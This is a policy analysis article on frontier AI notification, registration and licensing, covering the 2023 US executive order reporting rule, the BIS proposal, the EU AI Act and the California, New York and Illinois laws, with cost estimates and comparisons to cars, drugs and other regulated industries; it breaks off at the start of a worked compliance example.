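# Government notification of frontier AI development compared with the rules for cars, drugs, nuclear materials and other industries

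## What notification, registration, approval and licensing mean, and who disagrees about them

Frontier AI notification is a legal requirement that companies building the most capable artificial intelligence models tell a public authority what they are building, how they have tested it, or what has gone wrong with it. Several governments impose such a requirement or are considering one. Defenders regard it as ordinary paperwork, like the filings that carmakers, drug companies and chemical firms have made for decades. Critics expect it to grow into a system in which nobody may release a model without official permission. Others, including the head of a leading AI company, think the law should give the government power to block a release. The disagreement is partly about words, because people use "registration" and "licensing" loosely even though the duties those words describe give a government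 very different powers.

### Frontier models and compute thresholds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined the term more specifically as a highly capable model, adaptable to many tasks, that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as letting a non-expert design a new biological weapon or evading human control. They chose the word "could" because many of the precautions they had in mind apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They acknowledged that their definition was too imprecise for use in regulation.

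Lawmakers have usually relied instead on a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. Engineers measure computation in arithmetic operations, called FLOPs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which his successor rescinded, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* gives this as 100 trillion trillion, or about five times the rumoured figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Such a threshold is attractive because a developer can estimate a model's training computation before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

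A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training gets cheaper, though. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, discusses a bill that paired a compute threshold with a monetary one. The two may at first have covered the same models. By early 2025, Anthropic had trained Claude 3.7 on just under 10^26 operations for a few tens of millions of dollars, well below the bill's monetary threshold. As training gets cheaper, a law that requires a model to meet both thresholds will miss some very large models, while a law that uses computation alone will gradually apply to smaller firms a duty that legislators wrote for the largest ones.

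Who can correct the number depends on whether it is in a statute or an agency rule. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* distinguishes definitions that a legislature enacts from those that an agency issues, and an agency can usually revise its own without a new statute. In a 2025 proposal for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems.

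### Six instruments

The table runs roughly from the lightest duty to the heaviest.

| Instrument | What the law asks | Can the authority say no? | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell an authority something, then carry on | No | Giving the motor agency a new address |
| Notification with a waiting period | Tell the authority, wait a fixed time, then proceed unless it objects | Yes, until the time runs out | Giving notice of a marriage at an English register office |
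| Registration | Enter a firm or product on an official list | Normally not on grounds of safety | Putting a new company on the companies register |
| Self-certification | Declare, with legal effect, that a product meets the standards | Not in advance; it checks afterwards | The CE mark on a toy |
| Approval | Obtain a decision before selling or using a particular product | Yes | A new lift that an inspector must pass before anyone rides in it |
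| Licence | Hold permission to carry on an activity | Yes, and it can add conditions or withdraw the permission | A driving licence |

The order is only rough, since a waiting period gives the recipient a veto that plain registration lacks. The name a statute uses can also be misleading. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, lists cars, medical devices, pesticides and securities offerings among the things that must be registered under American law. But the Environmental Protection Agency registers a pesticide only after judging its risks, so that "registration" is an approval. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, also treat disclosure, registration and licensing as separate instruments, and add auditing, which a government can combine with any of the requirements in the table.

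De facto licensing means that firms need official consent in practice, although no statute requires it. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, applies the term to the voluntary testing scheme that President Trump ordered in June 2026 and the steps his administration took around it: "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one."

### Five questions for a comparison

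Showing that another industry also has rules proves little. Five questions make the comparison exact enough to test.

1. What must the firm file? The answer ranges from a name and address to training plans, security measures and the results of safety tests.
2. When must it file? A duty that applies before training reaches a company's plans. One that applies before release reaches a finished product, and one that follows an accident reaches neither.
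3. Can the recipient say no? This separates notification from permission, and the honest answer sometimes lies in how officials behave, whatever the text provides.
4. What does compliance cost? Lawyers' and engineers' hours are the visible part. The weeks that a finished product spends waiting can cost far more, and no compliance budget records them.
5. What happened to innovation? Nobody can observe the products that a rule prevented. The evidence has to come from comparisons, such as an industry before and after a change in the law, or firms just above and just below a threshold.

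### The white paper of 2023

The distinction between notifying a government and needing its permission appeared early in the AI debate. *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose 24 authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes, proposed three building blocks: a process for writing safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. Licensing was the strictest option for compliance, listed after voluntary certification and penalties from a supervisory authority.

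Anderljung and colleagues thought governments could consider more reporting immediately. They set two conditions for licensing, which were evidence of potential large-scale harm and signs that other approaches were inadequate. They wrote that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. If the conditions were met, a government might license only deployment, as it does with drugs, or development as well, because models can be stolen or used internally before release. They cited two examples of permission at the development stage. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and the US Federal Select Agent Program requires laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens to register, undergo security checks and submit to inspection.

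The white paper therefore keeps the instruments legally separate but puts them in sequence, with reporting now and licences later if the evidence warrants them. Supporters of notification can cite it to show that reporting is separate from licensing and milder, while critics can cite it to show that reporting is meant to lead to licensing. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models that year. By the time of that analysis, however, the federal government was opposing any attempt by American states to regulate frontier AI.

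### Notification as routine

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University and one of the 24, has made the case for a light registry more persistently than anyone. In July 2023 she, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed national registries of large models, in a piece for the Carnegie Endowment (2023) that put the threshold slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4. The fuller design came a year later, when McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, with Hadfield as a co-author, specified what a developer would file before public deployment. The entry would cover:

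- the organisation, the model's functions and whether it is open-source;
- its size, general architecture, hardware and training computation;
- the amount, type and provenance of its training data;
- security measures, test results and plans for monitoring after release.

Developers would confirm or update their registry entries twice a year, and could keep full records for only the most capable models in a family. Firms that failed to comply would be fined a percentage of their annual turnover. The proposal says the registry "should not include licensing requirements or mandatory standards".

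They argue that this places little burden on developers because they already hold most of the information the form requires. Hadfield adds that the government would keep the filings confidential, and that the requirement would make companies keep good internal records of what they are building.

McKernon and colleagues argue that registration is normal because other industries require it, but several of their examples involve more than registration. Food facilities have a light duty, which is to give the Food and Drug Administration a name, an address, contact details and the categories of food they handle. The European chemicals law REACH, however, demands toxicological data and requires special authorisation for the most worrying substances, and American registries of nuclear devices and dangerous pathogens operate alongside licences, inspections or background checks. Registries are common,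 but in dangerous fields they usually accompany other controls, so they are weak evidence that registration is enough for a hazardous product.

The means of enforcement makes registration harder to distinguish from licensing. Commercial customers would have to verify that a model was registered before using it, much as an employer checks a new worker's right to work. This would bring in foreign developers and spare the state much of the policing. Hadfield points out that it would also let registration work as an "off-switch", because officials who discovered a serious enough danger could stop deployment by suspending the model's registration. A government that can remove a product from a list every buyer must check can withdraw permission, and that power is part of what defines a licence. Whether the scheme is still a registry depends on the grounds for suspension. It would be fair to call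 it one if the statute limited those grounds to false filings and demonstrated dangers, with a right of appeal.

### Notification as the first step to licensing

The 2023 US reporting rule drew objections before anyone had filed many reports under it. Truth on the Market's *Biden's AI Executive Order Sees Dangers Around Every Virtual Corner* (2023) accepted that transparency was a reasonable goal but warned that the new reporting duties could do more harm than good. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told a House subcommittee in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the rule would mainly produce "reams of filings to the Federal Government" and a precedent for presidents to regulate the economy without Congress.

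That argument is more about who may make the rule than about what notification turns into. His testimony does describe how weak duties can become stricter, but it concerns official guidance rather than notification. He noted that the Federal Trade Commission has often used published best practice to judge whether a company acted unfairly, so a company could be penalised for not following advice that was meant to be voluntary.

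The most direct statement that a mild scheme prepares the way for licensing concerns the executive order of June 2026. Dean Ball, a former member of the Trump administration, wrote that the order was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime", as quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Ball does not oppose all rules for frontier developers, and his Carnegie proposal sets out a way to regulate them. His point is that once agencies have the tests, the staff and the habit of seeing models before release, requiring developers to wait for their consent is a small addition. The same post shows that people close to Ball's position disagree with him. His colleague Samuel Hammond was less worried that review would turn into licensing. Chilson welcomed the order's explicit rejection of mandatory licensing, but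 worried that its lack of deadlines would let officials favor some companies over others. The order deals with government testing before release, so it is only indirect evidence about a duty merely to inform the government.

Supporters of reporting accept that duties can grow. *Reactions to the Executive Order*, a 2023 post from the blog thezvi, called the Biden duties "very mild reporting requirements" and accepted that further requirements might accumulate until they became a real burden, but did not expect this to happen. A reader replied that if the danger was plausible, the best time to resist was at the start. The registry's designers see it as a step towards possible further regulation. McKernon and colleagues list the development of new regulation among a registry's purposes, and Hadfield hopes it will be the "seed crystal" of whatever agencies the evidence justifies.

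Both camps expect that notification may be followed by stricter rules, but they disagree about what would bring those rules about. Hadfield expects evidence to do it, while Ball fears that the regulatory apparatus will be enough by itself. Their disagreement is about how institutions behave, so the history of other industries can help to resolve it.

A separate complaint is that regulation favours incumbents, which can be true even if notification never turns into anything else, because a fixed cost is a bigger burden for a firm of twenty people than for one of five thousand. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and suggested subsidies for smaller organisations. A high compute threshold spares small firms as long as only rich companies can reach it, but smaller firms can reach it too as training costs fall. The worry is stronger with licences. *AI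 Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* cites the many American states that demand hundreds of hours of training before someone may braid hair for money, a burden that stifles small businesses to guard against a minor risk of lice and infection. Frontier developers are in a very different position today, but the example shows that a licensing requirement can last for years with very little danger to justify it.

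### Notification as too weak

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei argued that disclosure had served its purpose and was no longer enough. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. He writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties while missing the real dangers. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy, he estimates that if a law set a rigid list of requirements for future models, 95% of the compliance effort could easily go to items of little importance, while some of the largest risks were missing from the list.

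What changed his mind was evidence, above all the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He now compares frontier models to "cars, airplanes, or drugs", useful products that can kill many people if someone designs or operates them badly, and takes the Federal Aviation Administration as his pattern. Models above a compute threshold would undergo mandatory testing by a qualified third party for four dangers:

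- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of control over AI systems;
- automated research that could speed up the other three.

The government could then "block or deter" a release it judged unacceptably risky. Amodei would confine the power to those four dangers and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He also accepts that models may come to resemble nuclear materials, which might require a stricter law.

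In the table's terms, this is close to approval. Anthropic would have to submit its own products, which counts somewhat in the proposal's favor, but it could also pay for the tests more easily than a newcomer could, so the objection about incumbents is stronger here than it is against a registry. The essay's history makes it harder to argue that regulation would stop at notification, because one of the industry's main supporters of disclosure laws asked for a power to stop releases about a year later. Critics of notification can say they predicted this. Amodei replies that the danger arrived first, and that disclosure was always meant to supply the evidence for a more precise law.

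### The comparison with selling a car

A simpler argument from cars is that anyone who sells one has to tell the government, so a company that builds a powerful AI model can hardly object to doing the same. Hadfield makes a related argument when she lists vehicle registration among the ordinary registries of modern life. The comparison counters the claim that a duty to inform is in itself oppressive or unheard of, but it does not settle how much a developer should have to disclose. The record of a car sale identifies a finished object and the people responsible for it, whereas under the American rule of 2023, developers had to report training runs they were still planning.

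Regulators can buy a car, take it apart and test it, relying on published engineering. Hadfield observes that they cannot do this with the most advanced models, whose workings are trade secrets and which even their makers do not fully understand. On that view, AI developers should have to tell the government more than carmakers do. Amodei cites cars in support of mandatory tests and a power to block releases, although American law lets carmakers certify their own vehicles but requires prior approval for aircraft and drugs. A comparison with cars could refer to registration by owners, self-certification by makers or recalls after sale, and each would lead to a different law for AI.

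## The American reporting rule for AI developers, 2023 to 2025

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was the first American attempt to make frontier developers report to the government. It lasted less than fifteen months. The section required only notification and gave no official the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

### What section 4.2 required

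The text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. This was the order's name for large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. Until the department wrote its own technical conditions, the duty applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
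- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

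Developers had to report their current and planned training, and how they protected it against intruders. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, the learned parameters a thief would need to run a copy, and how they protected those weights. They had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until federal guidance on such tests existed, this meant any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. The section did not itself require anyone to run the tests. Owners of large clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had.

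A president needs a statute to impose duties like these on private companies, and Congress had passed none for frontier AI. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to direct industry towards military needs during the Korean War. Section 705 lets the president demand reports and records needed to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. As Lawfare notes, this power is in Title VII, separate from the Act's core power of compulsion in Title I. Section 705 let the department demand reports but gave it no power to refuse a training run.

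### The proposed rule of September 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), best known for export controls, sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as likely developers. In September it proposed to make the reporting regular. The process proposed in the Federal Register (2024) would have worked as follows.

1. The duty applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, and to anyone located in the United States, who conducted or planned a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster. The proposal raised the networking speed that defined a cluster to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines share one data centre. It left biological models to a separate survey.
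2. Each quarter, by the 15th of January, April, July and October, the company would email BIS about any such activity, including plans for the next six months. A notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October.
3. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. They had to cover the subjects listed in the order, but BIS could ask about others.
4. If a filing was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. It would have seven days to answer any further questions meant to clarify its replies, and could ask for more time.
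5. A company with nothing new to report would confirm this for seven consecutive quarters, after which it could stop.

The six-month look-ahead did not impose a waiting period. A company that decided on 16 April to start a training run in May could have started it before telling BIS in July.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and that reporting would take respondents 5,000 hours a year in total. It also wrote that the computing threshold was higher than the training computation of "all or virtually all models in use", so the proposal was aimed mostly at future models.

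### What the paperwork would have cost

Divided among 15 companies, 5,000 hours is an average of 333 hours a year each, or about two working weeks of one person's time per quarterly report. BIS expected at most 15 companies, so this is the lowest average consistent with its estimate. With five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours a year.

The proposal gives neither an hourly cost nor the price of a training run. A run that only just required a report would have cost about as much as Claude 3.7, which *Boiler Wrecks* puts at a few tens of millions of dollars. Taking $30 million for the run, and assuming $300 an hour for engineers and lawyers:

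Reporting cost as a share of training cost = (333 × $300) ÷ $30,000,000 ≈ 0.33%

The table varies the hours and adds a larger run costing $300 million, in line with the hundreds of millions that Ball and Ramakrishnan thought frontier developers were spending on their systems.

| Hours per company per year | Cost at $300 an hour | Share of a $30 million run | Share of a $300 million run |
|---|---|---|---|
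| 333 (15 companies) | $100,000 | 0.33% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 (five companies) | $300,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3,330 (ten times the BIS average) | $1 million | 3.3% | 0.33% |

Three industry groups said the estimate was too low, though none offered its own figure. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, wrote that BIS "vastly underestimates" the work, and SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, made the same complaint. U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said a report would need input from lawyers and from the people who run the computing infrastructure, build and test the models, and forecast customers' demand. For the paperwork to cost a tenth of a $30 million run, each company would have to spend 10,000 hours on it, which is thirty times the BIS average and about a year's work for five full-time employees. The cost of the paperwork was therefore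 a weak argument against the rule, at least at 2024 prices.

The calculation leaves out other burdens that could matter more, including legal risk. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) warned that a company that failed to notify could face compelled disclosure, criminal prosecution or both, so lawyers have reason to worry about when an idea for a training run becomes a plan that the company must report. The definition of training made this harder to judge, since it covered any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning after the main run. CCIA asked BIS to list the activities that did not count.

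Reporting also created a risk of leaks. The filings would have described the location of clusters and the defences around model weights, and companies were to send their notices by email. Suppose, for illustration, that a company faced a 1% chance each year of a leak that cost it $100 million. Its expected annual loss would be $1 million, ten times the paperwork cost in the first row of the table. Even a small risk to trade secrets can therefore cost a company more than the hours spent on paperwork.

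The reporting rule would probably have caused only modest delays, because developers did not have to wait for an answer. It could still have held up a model if the specialists needed to finish it had to spend a week answering questions about it.

The duty could also have grown, because BIS could add questions without amending the rule and the order required the department to keep updating the thresholds. Some commenters wanted more requirements from the start. Chaudhry (2024), in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, written for the Future of Life Institute, asked for wider quarterly reporting, a confidential channel for employees and a registry of chips. The law firm Dorsey (2024) told clients that the rule did not itself restrict development but would collect information that could lead to further regulation.

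Bullock (2024), a supporter of the rule, similarly called it "an important first step in the regulation of frontier models" in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, because officials would learn what to ask for and how to interpret the answers. Bullock's summary of OpenAI's comment includes a possible safeguard, a request that BIS collect only standardised information relevant to national security and use it solely to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available.

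### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

The most serious objection concerned the president's authority. At a March hearing recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), Nancy Mace, the subcommittee's chairwoman, cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general arguing that the Act lets the government promote production but not act as gatekeeper to a new technology. Mace added that the country was not at war, and that if AI was an emergency it was a permanent one, so the new powers had no natural end. Chilson, who also testified, accepted that the president could lawfully order many of the other actions in the executive order, but he called section 4.2, which placed new obligations on private companies, a misuse of the Act. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, asked BIS to withdraw the rule.

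Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI* for the Mercatus Center, made the argument from the Act's history. Presidents had used the Act to obtain physical goods in a crisis, including strategic minerals, an oil pipeline and, during the pandemic, ventilators. Mehra argued that reports about software development had little to do with producing or stockpiling anything. Mehra thought recent presidents had already overstretched the Act, for example when Biden used it to relieve a shortage of baby formula, and that the AI order stretched it further.

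BIS answered that AI was already part of the defence industry. Makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software were using it, so the government needed to know which companies could supply advanced models, whether those models were reliable and secure, and what an enemy might do with them.

Bullock made the fuller legal defence of the rule. Congress has widened the Defense Production Act's definition of national defence to include homeland security and critical infrastructure, and section 705 does not limit the government to one-off surveys. Presidents of both parties had used the Act for purposes far removed from arms production, such as supplying natural gas to California during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. BIS had also surveyed the AI industry under section 705 in 1994.

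Bullock has the better case on the wording of the statute. Mehra accepts that Biden could plausibly trace the disclosure duties to section 705, and a passage of the Act that she quotes covers "peacetime" as well as emergencies, which undercuts the claim that it is only an emergency law. The attorneys general were also objecting to gatekeeping, which the section did not authorise. The critics had a stronger argument that this use of the power was new. Bullock acknowledges that the government had used section 705 mainly for surveys that ended in a single assessment, whereas this reporting would continue indefinitely and its purposes could change. He thought a lawsuit unlikely because the companies that would probably have to bring it had not objected to mandatory reporting in principle, and the legal question was never definitively settled.

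### Compute, open-source projects and secrecy

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) supported collecting information about the industry but criticised using computing power to decide who must report, because a threshold might capture harmless models and miss more efficient ones that were dangerous. The think tank wanted thresholds based on performance. The advocacy group Encode supported the rule and considered compute thresholds probably the best measure of risk then available. However, it urged BIS to replace or modify them as soon as possible, and warned that small models trained on biological data could be just as dangerous.

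A performance threshold would have conflicted with early reporting, because BIS wanted to learn of training runs up to six months in advance, before there was a model to test. BIS could have used computing power to trigger the first notice and test results to decide how much more a company had to report. Even the simpler threshold, based on computing power alone, needed a standard counting method because companies calculate training computation differently. SIIA and CCIA both recommended the method that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed.

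The Center for Data Innovation also worried about open-source projects, whose contributors may work informally in several countries with no clear owner of the weights. BIS's definition of a company included universities and any organised group of people. Few informal groups could have paid for a training run of 10^26 operations in 2024, so this was mostly a future problem, as was SIIA's concern for start-ups.

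The commenters' worries about secrecy were more immediate. Mace quoted John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who feared that the filings would amount to a "target list" for foreign hackers. BIS said in the proposal that it would treat everything as confidential under section 705, which forbids disclosure unless the president finds that secrecy would harm the national defence. That is a reasonable answer to the fear of official publication, although the trade groups also wanted an explicit exemption from freedom of information requests. But confidential treatment does not protect the filings from theft. SIIA objected to sending sensitive information by email, because an intruder who could read the inbox would find both the encrypted attachment and the password sent separately. It suggested a secure portal, which BIS could have adopted at little cost and without weakening the duty to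 report.

SIIA's comment also suggests how reporting can raise questions about permission. SIIA asked BIS to focus less on a "pause" in development or deployment, and to recognise that outside evaluators are usually not in a position to judge whether a model is suitable for release. The questionnaire had evidently moved from what companies were building towards when they would stop. Asking a company about its plans for stopping is very different from ordering it to stop, but a regulator would need the same information for both.

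### Revocation and the evidence on innovation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. The quarterly system never operated, and the main filing under section 4.2 was the survey of January 2024. Bullock had predicted that reporting was "here to stay" unless the next administration changed course. Because the reporting duty was created by executive order, a later president could end it by revoking the order. Developers' present duties come mainly from American states and the European Union.

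It is also unclear whether any finished model had exceeded the main threshold by then, because developers seldom publish how much computation they use for training. BIS had found few or no models above the threshold in September 2024, and Claude 3.7 was still just below it in early 2025. Companies may have been planning or running larger training jobs, which they would have had to report under the proposal, but their answers to the survey were confidential.

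The episode provides very little evidence about how compulsory reporting affects innovation. Mace told the hearing that compulsory disclosure could scare off new developers or drive them abroad. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat, replied by quoting an earlier witness, "Brakes help you drive faster". Neither offered a measurement. AI development continued after the January survey, but the survey went to the leading developers at the same time, so there is no obvious group of similar companies to compare them with. The effect of one set of confidential questions would also be hard to separate from other influences on the industry.

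If the rule had been in force for several years, researchers might have been able to test its effects properly. They could have compared companies on either side of the threshold, as economists have done with merger filings, or looked for an unusual number of training runs that stopped just short of 10^26 operations. Claude 3.7 is a single case and cannot show whether anyone was avoiding the rule.

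According to Bullock, Anthropic's comments on the rule included requests for reports twice a year instead of four times, more time to answer questions, clearer definitions and better security. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claimed that mandatory reporting would prevent it from building models. Large companies have reasons to be polite to a regulator, and may not mind a burden that is heavier for smaller rivals. Their comments are therefore better evidence of the burden on established developers than of the burden on companies that might have tried to enter the field.

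## What AI developers must tell governments today

Since the federal reporting rule lapsed in January 2025, the main Western duties on frontier developers have come from the European Union and three American states: California, New York and Illinois. None of these laws makes a developer wait for an answer before it trains or releases a model. Some of the duties are already binding and others start over the next year or so:

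- **2 August 2025:** the EU's notification duty began to apply, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman, along with the duty to report serious incidents.
- **1 January 2026:** California's SB 53 took effect.
- **2 August 2026:** the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU duties.
- **1 January 2027:** New York's RAISE Act takes effect, as do registration and incident reporting in Illinois.
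- **2 August 2027:** the EU duties reach models that were on the European market before August 2025.
- **1 January 2028:** Illinois begins to require independent audits.

### The European Union

Among developers of general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act places the heaviest duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk", roughly meaning models capable enough to do large-scale harm. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, Article 51 covers models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations does so. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate other models. The European threshold is a tenth of the American states' figure, so it covers models that no state counts as frontier models.

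The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. The developer may argue in the same filing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its classification and the duties that come with it, but the developer can still release it. If a developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model after learning of it by other means. The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets.

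The deadline can fall before training starts. According to Recital 112 of the Act, developers allocate computing power well in advance, so they can know before a run is complete that it will cross the threshold. The American proposal of 2024 had a similar purpose but would have required quarterly reports, whereas Article 52 requires one notice for each model.

Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but a voluntary code of practice, which most of the leading developers have signed, sets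 deadlines of two to fifteen days depending on the harm.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 it can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that ignores the request risks the same fine. These powers go beyond notification, because the Commission can use them to block a model. It must find a reason to do so and then act, whereas a licensing authority can hold up a model simply by not replying. The Commission learns which models exist from the Article 52 notice, which does not itself give anyone the power to block them.

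### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. It centers on catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

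A large frontier developer, which is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must do four things:

- publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and comply with it;
- publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or before, with summaries of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses;
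- report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

California's statute mostly requires developers to publish information. They must send only the summaries and incident reports to officials, and they don't have to announce training runs. State officials therefore learn about a model later than the Commission does, and later than federal officials would have under the revoked rule.

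Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a shorter transparency report. But the penalty clause, which sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, covers only large developers. A well-funded start-up with no revenue could train a frontier model without having to publish a safety framework, and would face no civil penalty under that clause if it did not report an incident.

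SB 53 also makes a developer's own promises enforceable. Suppose a large developer promises in its framework not to release a model with a certain hacking ability until it has installed a certain safeguard. If it releases the model without the safeguard, the attorney general can sue for a penalty, just as if the company had filed no framework. However, the state cannot choose what the company promises, and a cautious lawyer will advise the company to word its promises vaguely.

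### New York

New York began with a stricter law. The earlier text of the RAISE Act, which Counsel Stack reproduces, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* lists penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and up to $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version repealed the earlier text, including the ban on risky deployment.

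The ban would have let the state argue in court that a release was too dangerous, but it would not have required approval beforehand, as a licence does. Under the final version, the state can argue only that a developer failed to disclose something, made a false statement or broke its own framework. New York's legislature thus started with some control over releases and settled for disclosure, whereas critics of notification expect mild duties to grow into control over releases.

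The duties in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now largely follow California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment also replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with one based on revenue, as in California. The main differences are that New York requires developers to set out the framework "in detail", gives them 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, and sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

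New York also added a registration requirement. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts for officials. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

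The section creates an ordinary registration requirement, although its opening words, taken alone, read like a licensing law. It gives the office no grounds for refusing a complete statement and no power to suspend one. A company that fails to file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, plus any fees it owes. The system is closer to a company register than to the registry Hadfield proposed, in which suspending a model's entry would stop its deployment.

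The office could ask for more information without a new statute. It decides the form and contents of the statement, and under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law), it may consider further reporting requirements by rule, including requiring that safety frameworks be sent to the office. The legislature would probably have to act before the office could refuse a filing because it thought a model unsafe.

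### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. It copies much of the other two laws, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, the same as in New York. These reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

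Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final act, a developer would each year hire an outside firm in which it has no financial interest and give that firm access to the unredacted records it needs. The auditor would report whether the developer had substantially complied with the law's transparency rules, describe any material deviations and assess internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy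 to the state.

Under the Illinois scheme, an auditor checks whether the company keeps its promises and follows the law, but does not have to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. A bad report would embarrass the company and might help the attorney general bring a case, but it would not block the model's release. The scheme still goes further than notification, because an outsider now examines the developer's claims.

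### A worked example

Suppose a company with $1 billion in annual revenue decides on 4 January 2027 to train a model with 3×10^26 operations and release it in the EU and all three states. Training starts on 1 February and runs at a constant rate for 90 days, and the company releases the model on 1 June.

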